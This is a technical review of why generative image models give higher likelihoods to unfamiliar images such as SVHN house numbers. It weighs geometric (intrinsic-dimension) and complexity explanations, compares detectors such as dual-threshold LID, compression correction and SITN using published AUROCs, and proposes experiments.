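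These results count against the idea that better average fit brings better detection, but not against Zhang and colleagues' version, in which training improves the average fit while leaving errors in regions the training data never reach. The earlier experiment in which a smaller Glow beat the "true" one follows the same pattern. The smaller Glow had a worse likelihood, 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its likelihoods fell further on CelebA than on the in-distribution images.

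Lu and colleagues went further and trained new models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most complicated ones. These models could not fit CIFAR-10 as a whole. The new Glow still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images almost exactly as the original did, with a correlation of 1.00 to two decimals. The correlations were 0.91 and 0.98 for PixelCNN++ at two points in training, and 0.80 and 0.94 for iGPT.

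The preference for simple images therefore doesn't depend on a good fit to the whole dataset. But a PixelCNN++ trained on a single image did not preserve the ranking (correlation 0.13). Lu and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to the colours and textures of that image. Untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ models showed no preference either, whereas an untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained Glow.

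### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

Two existing flows would be enough to check how much mass a CIFAR-10 model gives to house numbers. Let p be the density of the CIFAR-10 flow and q the density of a flow trained on SVHN. Take the set A of all images for which p(x) is at most 2⁻ᵏ q(x). The mass that the CIFAR-10 flow gives to this set is

∫_A p(x) dx ≤ 2⁻ᵏ ∫_A q(x) dx ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

because q can't integrate to more than 1. In 2018, the CIFAR-10 Glow encoded house numbers with about 1,020 more bits per image, on average, than the SVHN Glow did. If 95% of house numbers had a gap of at least 100 bits, the set containing them would have a mass below 10⁻³⁰ under the CIFAR-10 model. The published averages don't show how the gap varies between images, but anyone with both models could measure it, without estimating a dimension.

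A tiny mass would fit both accounts, so researchers would also need to know the shape of the dense region. Lu and colleagues found that adding very weak Gaussian noise to SVHN images lowered their likelihood under Glow from above that of CIFAR-10 images to below it. They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but the pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which matches a noise standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels. The dense region around SVHN images must be narrow in many directions, but they added noise only to SVHN, so the experiment doesn't show that this region is narrower than the one around CIFAR-10 images.

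The energy model of Guth and colleagues could be used for that comparison because it covers every noise level and scores 50,000 images in 12 seconds, compared with more than three hours for a standard score network. The density after adding noise reflects the probability mass nearby, so the geometric account predicts that, under a model trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers start with a higher density than photographs and fall below them as the noise grows. Guth and colleagues made such measurements only on images like those in the training data.

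Guth and colleagues also provide a way to separate two sources of estimation error. They trained two models on separate halves of ImageNet. With 100,000 training images each, the models gave nearly identical log densities to individual images, though they needed the most data to agree on images with high density. If two such models also agreed on house numbers, the high density there could not come from the particular images in one training set. It would have to come from a bias that both networks share, which Guth and colleagues say their test can't detect.

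The most direct test of the poor-fit view would be to train increasingly accurate models on the same data and compare the average likelihood each assigns to test photographs, its own samples and images of house numbers. As the models improve, the likelihoods of test photographs and samples should converge. If the geometric account is right, house numbers should stay above both. If misfit on ordinary images causes the reversal, the gap between house numbers and the other two should shrink.

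Flows have improved enough to make this worthwhile. On 64 by 64 ImageNet images, Glow reaches 3.81 bits per dimension and TarFlow 2.99. Guth and colleagues warn that image preparation and other details can shift such figures by 0.5 bits or more, so all the models in the series would need the same data and evaluation.

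## Do the results support the geometric account or only a link with simple images?

Pictures of house numbers are simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10. If LID estimates fall whenever pictures get simpler, a detector that uses them will reject house numbers whether or not the model assigns them much probability mass. The detector's success would then show that LID tracks simplicity, but it would not test the geometric account's claim about mass. Researchers had already built a detector based on simplicity in 2019, without using dimension.

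### Likelihood and compressed size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and compared likelihoods across 12 datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits on plain backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest.

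They then simplified noise images by averaging the pixels within larger and larger square blocks, and the likelihood rose. Blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide leave 3,072, 768, 192, 48, 12 and 3 free values, so the dimension fell at every step. But averaging more pixels also reduced the contrast and made the images easier to compress, so the test can't show whether dimension was responsible.

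They measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed file, without its header, in bits per dimension. Across all the datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Diffusion models show a similar effect. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels.

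### The compression correction

The compression correction, one of the baselines for the dual-threshold detector, subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, so a high score marks an image as probably OOD. Serrà and colleagues measure both terms in bits per dimension. Under their PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood averaged 2.21 for test photographs and 1.19 for house numbers. Suppose the compressor compresses a photograph to 4.5 bits per dimension and a house number to 3.0. The scores are −2.29 and −1.81, so the house number correctly scores higher. If the photograph compressed to 3.9 bits, its score would be −1.69, and it would wrongly score higher than the house number. On these averages, the correction works only if the photograph's compressed size is more than 1.02 bits per dimension larger than the house number's.

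Noise still looks unfamiliar after the correction. It averaged 8.22 bits per dimension under the model, and no lossless compressor can average fewer than 8 bits per dimension on it, so its average score is at most 0.22.

The correction counts as a likelihood ratio because a compressor that encodes an image in C bits implicitly assigns it the probability 2⁻ᶜ. For any decodable code, these probabilities sum to at most 1. The score is then the base-2 logarithm of the compressor's probability divided by the model's, per dimension. If both explanations are equally probable beforehand, a score above 0 favours the compressor. Serrà and colleagues list 0 as one possible cut-off, but the house number in the example scores −1.81, so this cut-off would accept it as in-distribution. They evaluated the score as a ranking, which needs no fixed cut-off.

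For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. However, performance depends heavily on the choice of compressor. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Bomatter and colleagues object that the complexity estimate can be arbitrary, and that unusual kinds of data may have no suitable compressor.

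### When the training images are simpler

The correction lowers the score of any image that compresses badly. This helps when the training images are more complicated than the unfamiliar ones, but hurts when the unfamiliar images are more complicated. In the latter case, Kamkari and colleagues found a large loss in AUROC with their spline flow, whereas Kim and Yoon, using a residual flow, found almost no loss for SVHN but a severe one for MNIST.

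| Training data / unseen data | Spline flow, likelihood | Spline flow, corrected | Residual flow, likelihood | Residual flow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.026 | 0.794 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.979 | 0.341 |

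The score of Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio fell even more with the spline flow, to 0.302 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.099 for SVHN against CelebA. In Kim and Yoon's test, it still scored 0.964 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

Kamkari and colleagues also varied the weight λ of the correction, using the score log p(x) + λm(x), where m(x) is the compressed size and λ is 1 in the original method. Some weights fixed the reversed pairs but did badly on the pairs that plain likelihood handles well.

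The averages show why the weight λ is hard to choose. Let G be the extra bits per dimension that the compressor needs for a photograph compared with a house number. A model trained on CIFAR-10 ranks the two correctly if λG is larger than the likelihood gap in favour of house numbers, which was 1.075 bits per dimension for the 2018 Glow. A model trained on SVHN ranks them correctly if λG is smaller than its own gap in favour of house numbers. If each model encodes its own dataset better than the other model does, the SVHN model's gap is larger, so some weight satisfies both conditions. But a user with only one dataset can't compute both limits, and individual images vary around the averages.

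The comparison with the dual-threshold detector is not quite even. Kamkari and colleagues say that their table uses the best values of λ, but λ = 0 would have given an AUROC of 0.987 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 instead of 0.771, so they can't have chosen λ separately for each pair of datasets. The dual-threshold AUROC comes from a frontier whose thresholds are chosen separately for each pair.

### File size in place of LID

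A fairer comparison would keep the two thresholds but replace LID with compressed size. When Serrà and colleagues treated large files as suspicious, compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so treating small files as suspicious gives 0.923. The frontier for two scores can't fall below either score alone, so a rule that requires a high likelihood and a large file would reach at least 0.923 on this pair. LID alone scored 0.936 with the flow and 0.944 with the diffusion model. With the datasets swapped, the rule using compressed size would keep the flow's 0.987.

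File size alone therefore reproduces almost all of the detector's success on the best-known case of the paradox, without a trained model or an estimate of probability mass. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, file size gives 0.586 and the dual-threshold flow gives 0.655, so LID may add some information there.

*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) describes a detector of this kind, which fits a Gaussian mixture to an image's complexity and the Gaussian term of a flow's likelihood. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a Gaussian mixture over several statistics had an AUROC of 0.892 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.993 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Both are ordinary AUROCs, computed from a single score rather than a frontier.

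### How closely LID follows image complexity

In the paper that introduced FLIPD, Kamkari and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between LID estimates and PNG file size within each dataset. The score-matrix method in the table is the one the 2024 detector uses for diffusion models.

| LID estimator | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score matrix | 0.864 | 0.480 | 0.894 | 0.573 |
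| FLIPD | 0.837 | 0.883 | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Local PCA | 0.413 | 0.010 | 0.302 | −0.008 |

They also sorted 4,096 images from each dataset by their FLIPD estimates. The images with the highest estimates had more detail and texture than those with the lowest. The same was true of large images they ran through Stable Diffusion.

These correlations support LID as a measure of complexity, but they are awkward for the geometric account because they suggest that file size already captures much of what LID measures. The match is incomplete, though. The score-matrix estimates had correlations of only 0.480 and 0.573 on two datasets, although estimation error may explain that. FLIPD's correlation with file size fell as the noise level rose, and the researchers suspect that at high noise FLIPD reflects coarser, more meaningful differences between images. They also point out that even a perfect LID estimator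 need not have a correlation of 1 with file size.

### Evidence that LID is more than file size

An image's LID depends on the manifold that contains it, while its file size is the same for every model. This difference matters for the MNIST flow, for example.

Under that flow, clothing has a higher LID than real digits in nearly every pair. But digits generated by the flow must have higher LIDs than clothing, because likelihood alone ranked those two sets in the wrong order and adding a minimum-LID threshold separated them. Clothing's LIDs therefore fall between those of generated and real digits, even though the two kinds of digits look alike.

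The geometric account can explain that order, because the flow's own samples lie where it puts its probability mass, but visible simplicity can't. The compression correction had an AUROC of only 0.026 for generated digits against clothing, but it would also fail if generated digits had larger files and the difference were too small to make up for their very low likelihoods. Their files could be larger because a flow's samples may contain faint noise that a viewer overlooks and a lossless compressor has to store. Comparing the file sizes of generated digits and clothing would show whether LID detects anything here that a compressor misses.

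### Dimension and entropy

Low dimension and low entropy predict many of the same reversals, because one contributes to the other. As in the Gaussian mixture, entropy follows the logarithm of volume. For data spread uniformly over a region that has extent σ in k directions and thickness ε in the remaining d − k, the volume is σᵏ εᵈ⁻ᵏ and the entropy is

H = k log σ + (d − k) log ε = d log ε + k log(σ/ε)

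Each extra dimension adds log(σ/ε) to the entropy, so if two datasets share the same σ and ε, the one with fewer dimensions has the lower entropy. The entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem then predicts a reversal when the lower-dimensional dataset is the unfamiliar one and the entropy gap is large enough. The geometric account allows a reversal under the same conditions.

The formula lets us check whether dimension alone could produce the entropy gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If the 2018 Glow models fitted their own datasets perfectly, the gap would be 1.407 bits per coordinate, or about 4,320 bits per image. With a thickness of one grey level and an extent of 256 levels, each dimension contributes 8 bits, so the datasets would have to differ by 540 dimensions. Even if each dimension extended as far as the longest straight line in pixel space, from black to white in every coordinate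 at once, it would contribute only 13.8 bits, and the datasets would still have to differ by more than 310 dimensions.

The measured differences in dimension are much smaller than the entropy gap would require. Kim and colleagues list two neighbour-based estimates for each whole dataset: 26 and 11 for CIFAR-10, and 19 and 7 for SVHN. Such methods underestimate high dimensions, but for dimension to explain the gap, the difference of 7 would have to be about 45 times too small. Unless the true dimensions are far higher, most of the gap comes from how widely the images vary along each direction rather than from the number of directions.

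Changing contrast separates the two explanations. Halving the contrast of every photograph is a smooth invertible change, so the photographs' manifold keeps its dimension k but shrinks by half in each direction, and the entropy in the formula falls by k bits. If k were 500, the low-contrast set would be 2⁵⁰⁰ times as dense for the same mass, and its LID would be unchanged as long as every direction stayed much wider than ε. Real models also give lower-contrast images higher likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues raised likelihoods by moving pixels towards mid-grey, and Guth and colleagues found that an image's probability falls as its dynamic range grows.

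Kim and colleagues provide another hint that extent matters. They represented images using independent component analysis, which finds components that are as statistically independent as possible, and trained RealNVP on 30 to 1,024 of them. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For CelebA against SVHN, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. They also proved that, for a perfect model of independent components, the lower bound on the likelihood gap becomes more negative in proportion to the number of components if the entropy difference is large enough.

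The ranking was still reversed with 30 components. If both datasets vary in all 30 directions, they have the same dimension, and only a difference in extent could explain the reversal. Kim and colleagues did not measure the dimension after reducing the components, so this remains possible.

A dataset can also have high entropy even when many of its images are simple. For example, an out-of-distribution dataset that is half random noise and half single-colour images has an entropy of about 4 bits per dimension, compared with at most 3.464 for CIFAR-10. The identity therefore implies that a perfect CIFAR-10 model would give this dataset a lower average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Under an actual model, the single-colour images would still easily pass a likelihood threshold. Both LID and file size can flag each of them.

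### What successful detection proves

Kamkari and colleagues conclude that their results "strongly support our geometric explanation". That conclusion combines three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The experiments show that LID separates the datasets in the direction the geometric account predicts, with two kinds of model and for both real and generated photographs.

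House numbers never appear in the model's samples, so we can soundly infer that the model gives them little probability mass. The detector's AUROC adds no further support for this inference.

The third claim is that the mass is small despite the high density because the dimension is low. Nobody has tested this directly. The detector would succeed whether this claim is true or LID only tracks simplicity, so its success is weak evidence for the claim. The order of the MNIST flow's LIDs is better evidence, because it does not follow from simplicity.

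LID estimates are also too imprecise to measure probability mass. If one dimension offsets a 256-fold difference in density, an LID error of 13 dimensions changes the inferred mass by a factor of about 10³¹. That is more than enough to separate an image type that makes up half of a model's samples from one that no one would ever see. In Osada's tests with 3,072 coordinates, even the best estimator had average errors of 5 to 19 dimensions. The detector works without measuring mass because the datasets differ greatly in LID.

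### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Matching images by file size would test whether LID separates the datasets by anything other than simplicity. In about 8% of pairs, the house number has a larger file than the photograph, so a researcher could match each such house number with a photograph of equal size and compute the AUROC of LID on the matched images. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that LID separates the datasets only through simplicity.

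A researcher could test the link between LID and mass by training models on CIFAR-10 with house numbers making up 0%, 0.01%, 1% and 50% of the images. If house numbers had as low an LID in the 50% model as in the 0% model, low LID could not be a sign of low mass, and the detector would reject half of its own training distribution. Likelihood would also barely change, because raising the mass of a region of fixed shape from one in a million to one half adds only 19 bits to the log density, or 0.006 bits per dimension.

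Giving each block in the images of Serrà and colleagues a single random colour, instead of the average of many, could separate dimension from extent. Larger blocks would then reduce the dimension without reducing the contrast, and changing the contrast at a fixed block size would alter only the extent. Scoring both series with the same CIFAR-10 model would show which change raises the likelihood more, and whether the model's LID estimates follow the known number of free values.

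The sharpest test would use training images that are detailed but low-dimensional, such as one intricate texture that varies only in position, angle and brightness. The unfamiliar images would be smooth blends of colour with a hundred free coefficients and a similar extent in each direction. The geometric account implies that a model that generates good samples can't give the blends high density, because they have more dimensions than the training data. A model biased towards smooth images might do so. If the blends received higher likelihoods and never appeared among the samples, low dimension could not be the reason.

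## What the detector does when unfamiliar data are not simpler

The rival accounts also differ on whether familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. The typicality and entropy accounts require some overlap to explain why a perfect model fails, whereas Kamkari and colleagues assume there is none. They argue that overlap would make the task ill-posed, because one image could belong to both distributions. Their geometric account also assumes that unfamiliar data with high likelihood have a lower dimension than the training data. House numbers and photographs plausibly satisfy both assumptions, but many other pairs do not.

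### Datasets of similar complexity

Kamkari and colleagues also tested their detector on pairs of datasets in which neither is clearly simpler. Two of the datasets are new to this report: Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and EMNIST, which extends MNIST with handwritten letters. The results are AUROCs.

| Training data / unseen data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, dual threshold | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, dual threshold |
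|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.504 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| Fashion-MNIST / EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |

The best CIFAR result is barely better than chance. A threshold with 5% false alarms would reject about 8% of CIFAR-100 images, by the same normal-curve estimate that gave 69% for house numbers.

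CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same collection, Tiny Images, and have no class in common. They differ in what the photographs show, which neither likelihood nor LID measures. Likelihood depends mostly on local pixel patterns, and the buses in CIFAR-100 share these with the trucks in CIFAR-10. A photograph of a bus can also vary in about as many ways as a photograph of a truck, so their LIDs should be similar.

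In the mixture of two Gaussians, if the unfamiliar component has the same dimension and thickness as the common one, its density is only about δ times that of the common one, where δ is its small share of the mass. Nearly equal densities therefore require nearly equal masses. If a CIFAR-10 model assigns nearly equal densities to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the geometric account has the awkward implication that the model should often generate images like those in CIFAR-100. The detector would then be correct that these images have plenty of mass under the model, and the error would lie in the model, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Researchers could check this by running a CIFAR-100 classifier on the model's samples, though the classifier might mistake a blurry generated truck for a bus.

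The first assumption does not hold for Tiny ImageNet. Like CIFAR-10, it has classes for dogs, cats and cars, so some of its photographs are hardly out of distribution and a good detector should accept them.

Handwritten characters are easy to tell apart from clothing, so the last pair of datasets satisfies the first assumption, but the detector still does badly. The same model and thresholding rule scored 0.951 on MNIST and 0.596 on EMNIST. Likelihood ranks the EMNIST character above the clothing in about 61% of image pairs with the flow and 66% with the diffusion model, a mild form of the paradox. Rejecting images with high likelihood would therefore score 0.606 and 0.661, better than the dual-threshold detector. The detector probably does badly because EMNIST characters are more complicated than MNIST digits. A flow trained on MNIST gives them lower likelihoods than digits in almost 99%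 of image pairs. Their LIDs may therefore overlap with those of clothing, whereas those of MNIST digits fall clearly below.

### Resizing and uneven splits

How researchers prepare the images can matter as much as which detector they use. Bomatter and colleagues give the example of DiffPath, a 2024 detector by Heng and colleagues that measures how sharply an image's path through a diffusion model changes and bends. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, DiffPath scored 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match CelebA, but 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images instead.

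Enlarging an image makes each new pixel a blend of its neighbours, so a detector can succeed from blur alone. Enlargement also lowers the image's dimension at fine scales. Interpolating 32 by 32 colour images to 64 by 64 turns each image's 3,072 numbers into 12,288, but apart from rounding, the enlarged images all lie in a subspace of at most 3,072 dimensions, whatever their content. A LID threshold could therefore separate two datasets because of the enlargement alone.

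Kamkari and colleagues shrank their larger colour images to 32 by 32, which avoids this problem. But resizing can also change the statistics of fine detail, as Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* For models trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood scored 0.921 with the spline flow, 0.877 with the diffusion model, 0.728 with the continuous flow of Bomatter and colleagues and 0.582 with the residual flow of Kim and Yoon. These results differ in how the faces were prepared as well as in the model, since Kamkari and colleagues used a cropped version of CelebA.

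A different problem with SVHN is that its official training and test images do not follow the same distribution, as Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features an image classifier computes for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The distance was 3.3 between two separate samples of 10,000 SVHN training images and 16.7 between a training sample and a test sample. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

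The SVHN test images look simpler than the training images. A diffusion model and a variational autoencoder, both trained on SVHN, gave the test images higher likelihoods. Classifiers do about equally well on either split, which may be why nobody had noticed the difference. When Xiao and colleagues mixed the two sets and split them again at random, the likelihood gap disappeared.

When SVHN is the unfamiliar dataset, the mismatch probably makes the paradox look somewhat stronger than it would with a random split, because the test images are simple. When SVHN is the training dataset, its test images get misleadingly high likelihoods, and a LID threshold set on training images may reject more of them than the user intended.

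### Damaged photographs

Unfamiliar data can also show familiar things under changed conditions. Viviers and colleagues call this covariate shift and give lighting and camera faults as examples. Such changes can make an image simpler or more complicated.

Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 flow on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 1.00 for Gaussian noise, which makes images more complicated, and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, which makes them simpler. A dual-threshold detector should in principle catch the noise with its likelihood threshold and the blur with its LID threshold.

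Reduced contrast should be harder to detect, because it raised the likelihood (AUROC 0.19) but does not change the exact LID. A numerical estimate of LID might still fall, because some directions would become thin enough to drop below the cut-off. Kamkari and colleagues did not test damaged photographs, so we don't know how well the detector works on them.

### Mapping an image back to noise

Bomatter and colleagues' 2026 detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), does not assume that unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. It runs a continuous flow backwards from an image x to a vector z in the Gaussian space. If the flow is accurate and x comes from the training distribution, the entries of z behave like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A 32 by 32 colour image gives 3,072 entries, enough to test a single image.

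SITN applies two tests. The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted entries z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard Gaussian:

S = −D − (1/D) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The sum runs over i from 1 to D. For a Gaussian sample, S averages about 1. A vector of 3,072 ones has an S of about 3,113, even though its length is typical of a Gaussian sample, and a vector of zeros has an S of about 1,187.

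The second test checks for patterns across the entries of z. It computes the power of z at each spatial frequency, then divides the standard deviation of these values by their mean. The ratio is 1 for independent noise and higher if a few frequencies dominate. Some images of house numbers produced vectors with a visible checkerboard pattern, which this test detects.

SITN combines the tests by ranking each result among those of held-out training images and keeping the more extreme rank. This is the same idea as using the lower of an image's likelihood and LID percentiles. The table gives SITN's AUROCs beside those of the dual-threshold detector.

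| Training data / unseen data | SITN, continuous flow | Dual threshold, spline flow | Dual threshold, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.648 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.878 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.747 |

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because they come from different models and differently prepared faces, and because the dual-threshold AUROCs use labels to choose the best pairs of thresholds, while SITN has a single score. On the damaged photographs, SITN averaged 0.85 against 0.59 for likelihood, and its lowest result was 0.60, on photographs with altered contrast. Bomatter and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

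The argument that images from regions of little mass should not look like Gaussian noise is incomplete, because a tiny ball around an ordinary noise vector also has little mass. House numbers failed the tests in experiments with this flow, but another set of unfamiliar images could pass.

SITN comes with a guarantee about false alarms. One half of the held-out images sets the ranks for the two tests, and the other half sets the cut-off for the combined score. If the user wants a false-alarm rate of α and has n held-out images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

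α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

With 5,000 images, α = 5% and δ = 5%, this is just under 20%, so the guarantee is loose. In practice, the rate on CIFAR-10 test images stayed close to the chosen value. The guarantee holds only for new images from the same source as the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover SVHN's official test set. The proof covers any number of tests, as long as it is known for each one whether high or low values are suspicious, so the same procedure would work for likelihood and LID.

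SITN fails on flat backgrounds because the flow does not turn large patches of constant colour into Gaussian noise, so the patches remain visible in z. This happens with CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers, so the Anderson–Darling test flags some familiar images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause. A LID threshold is likely to reject many of the same photographs, because images with blank backgrounds tend to have low dimension.

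### Images with too many dimensions

The detector rejects an image if its LID is too low but never if it is too high. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, studied generated images that break the rules of their subject, such as hands with six fingers. They estimated LID much as Guth and colleagues did, from the error that remains after the model denoises a slightly noisy image. Among 128 generated hands that people had labelled correct or faulty, the faulty ones tended to have higher LIDs. LID separated the two groups better than two other measures of instability.

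They explain this by proposing that the model's distribution has extra directions around a faulty hand, such as one in which the number of fingers changes. They also altered the last part of sampling to lower LID where it was unusually high, and the share of hands that annotators judged faulty fell from 29.3% to 9.0%.

Only the likelihood threshold could catch such images. In a region 256 times as wide as it is thick, each extra dimension lowers the log-likelihood by 8 bits, so ten extra dimensions lower it by 80 bits. Guth and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ by up to about 46,500 bits, so a drop of 80 bits would rarely push an image below the threshold.

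A mass-based detector may also be the wrong tool for finding these images. Nearly a third of the hands the model generated were faulty, so the model assigns faulty hands substantial probability. They are out of distribution relative to the real hands but not relative to the model's distribution, which is the only one the detector can use.

An upper limit on LID would help with hands on plain backgrounds but not in general. Sobieski and colleagues point out that in a model trained on varied images, a correct hand in front of an intricate pattern can have the same LID as a faulty one on a plain background. They also cite an earlier finding that LID collapses for images a model has memorised. The model's density around such an image is high but extends in few directions, so the dual-threshold detector could reject it even though a training image is in-distribution by definition.

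### Tables of numbers

The paradox is rare in tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements. Kim and colleagues count failures only relative to rival detectors, but this misses almost no cases where likelihood does worse than chance. Plain likelihood scored an AUROC below 0.5 on only one of their 47 datasets, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and 8 of the 13 rivals also scored below 0.5.

The first of their two reasons is that tables have fewer coordinates, and they prove that, for independent components, the possible size of a reversal depends on the number of coordinates. Suppose, for example, that each coordinate favours the unfamiliar data by a tenth of a standard deviation. Over d independent coordinates, the total advantage grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, so the AUROC falls from 0.35 with 30 coordinates to below 0.0001 with 3,072.

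Dimension magnifies both reversed and correct rankings, but it does not create the reversals. For example, when Kim and colleagues reduced SVHN from 1,024 independent components to 30, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.993 to 0.862.

The second reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measured this by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its ambient dimension. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image datasets, but 39% to 81% for the four tables they list. Of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the two best detectors, 82% had a ratio below one half, but this is hard to interpret without the same percentage for the other 19 tables. Kim and colleagues regard genomic tables, which can have many strongly related columns, as exceptions.

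The geometric account would predict the same rarity. A region with m fewer dimensions can be denser than the common one only if its share of the probability mass exceeds roughly (ε/σ)ᵐ. With σ/ε = 10 and a gap of 3 dimensions, the threshold is one in a thousand, so a few thousand samples would include some from that region. Gaps of hundreds of dimensions are possible in image datasets but not in a table with ten columns.

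### Speech

A recording of speech has thousands of closely related values, so one might expect the paradox to return. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the paradox in F5-TTS, a continuous flow that converts text to speech and was trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings. Their unfamiliar data were mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. A wrong vowel is about as complicated as the right one, so the task resembles CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 more than CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

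They cut each recording into individual sounds and ran the flow backwards from the whole recording to noise. To score one sound, they counted only the changes in density over that sound's part of the recording and treated the rest as context. They report an example of the paradox from the word "cat", where a mispronounced vowel got a higher likelihood than a correct one. Over the whole collection, though, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.641, so it was a weak detector, but mispronounced sounds still tended to get lower likelihoods than correct ones.

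Cao and colleagues then measured the shape of the path between the sound and the noise. Training encourages these paths to be straight, so a bent path might indicate an unfamiliar sound. One signal is the straight-line distance between the ends divided by the length of the path. A path that goes 3 units one way and then 4 at a right angle ends 5 units from its start, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71, while a straight path scores 1. A second signal is the average cosine of the angle between the movement so far and the overall movement.

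| Signal | AUROC on its own | AUROC relative to a second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Density of the noise vector | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Length of the noise vector | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Distance divided by path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Cosine along the path | 0.516 | 0.738 |

The path signals perform close to chance on their own and become useful only when compared with the same signal under another condition, such as a different context. As with likelihood ratios, the comparison can cancel what the two conditions share, such as the speaker's voice. Even the best of these signals performs far below a detector built on speech recognition, which scored 0.915.

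The poor results for the noise vector do not contradict SITN's results, because Cao and colleagues tested only the vector's density and length, which cannot reveal a pattern among its entries. They cite LID as a possible additional criterion but did not try it.

A later study, *Scoring L2 Pronunciation Without Synthesis* (2026), builds the comparison into the score and does not compute a likelihood. It mixes a learner's recording with noise and has a text-to-speech flow predict the velocity twice, once given the text the learner was reading and once given a different text or none. The score is the second squared error minus the first. If the learner pronounced the words well, the correct text should improve the prediction and raise the score.
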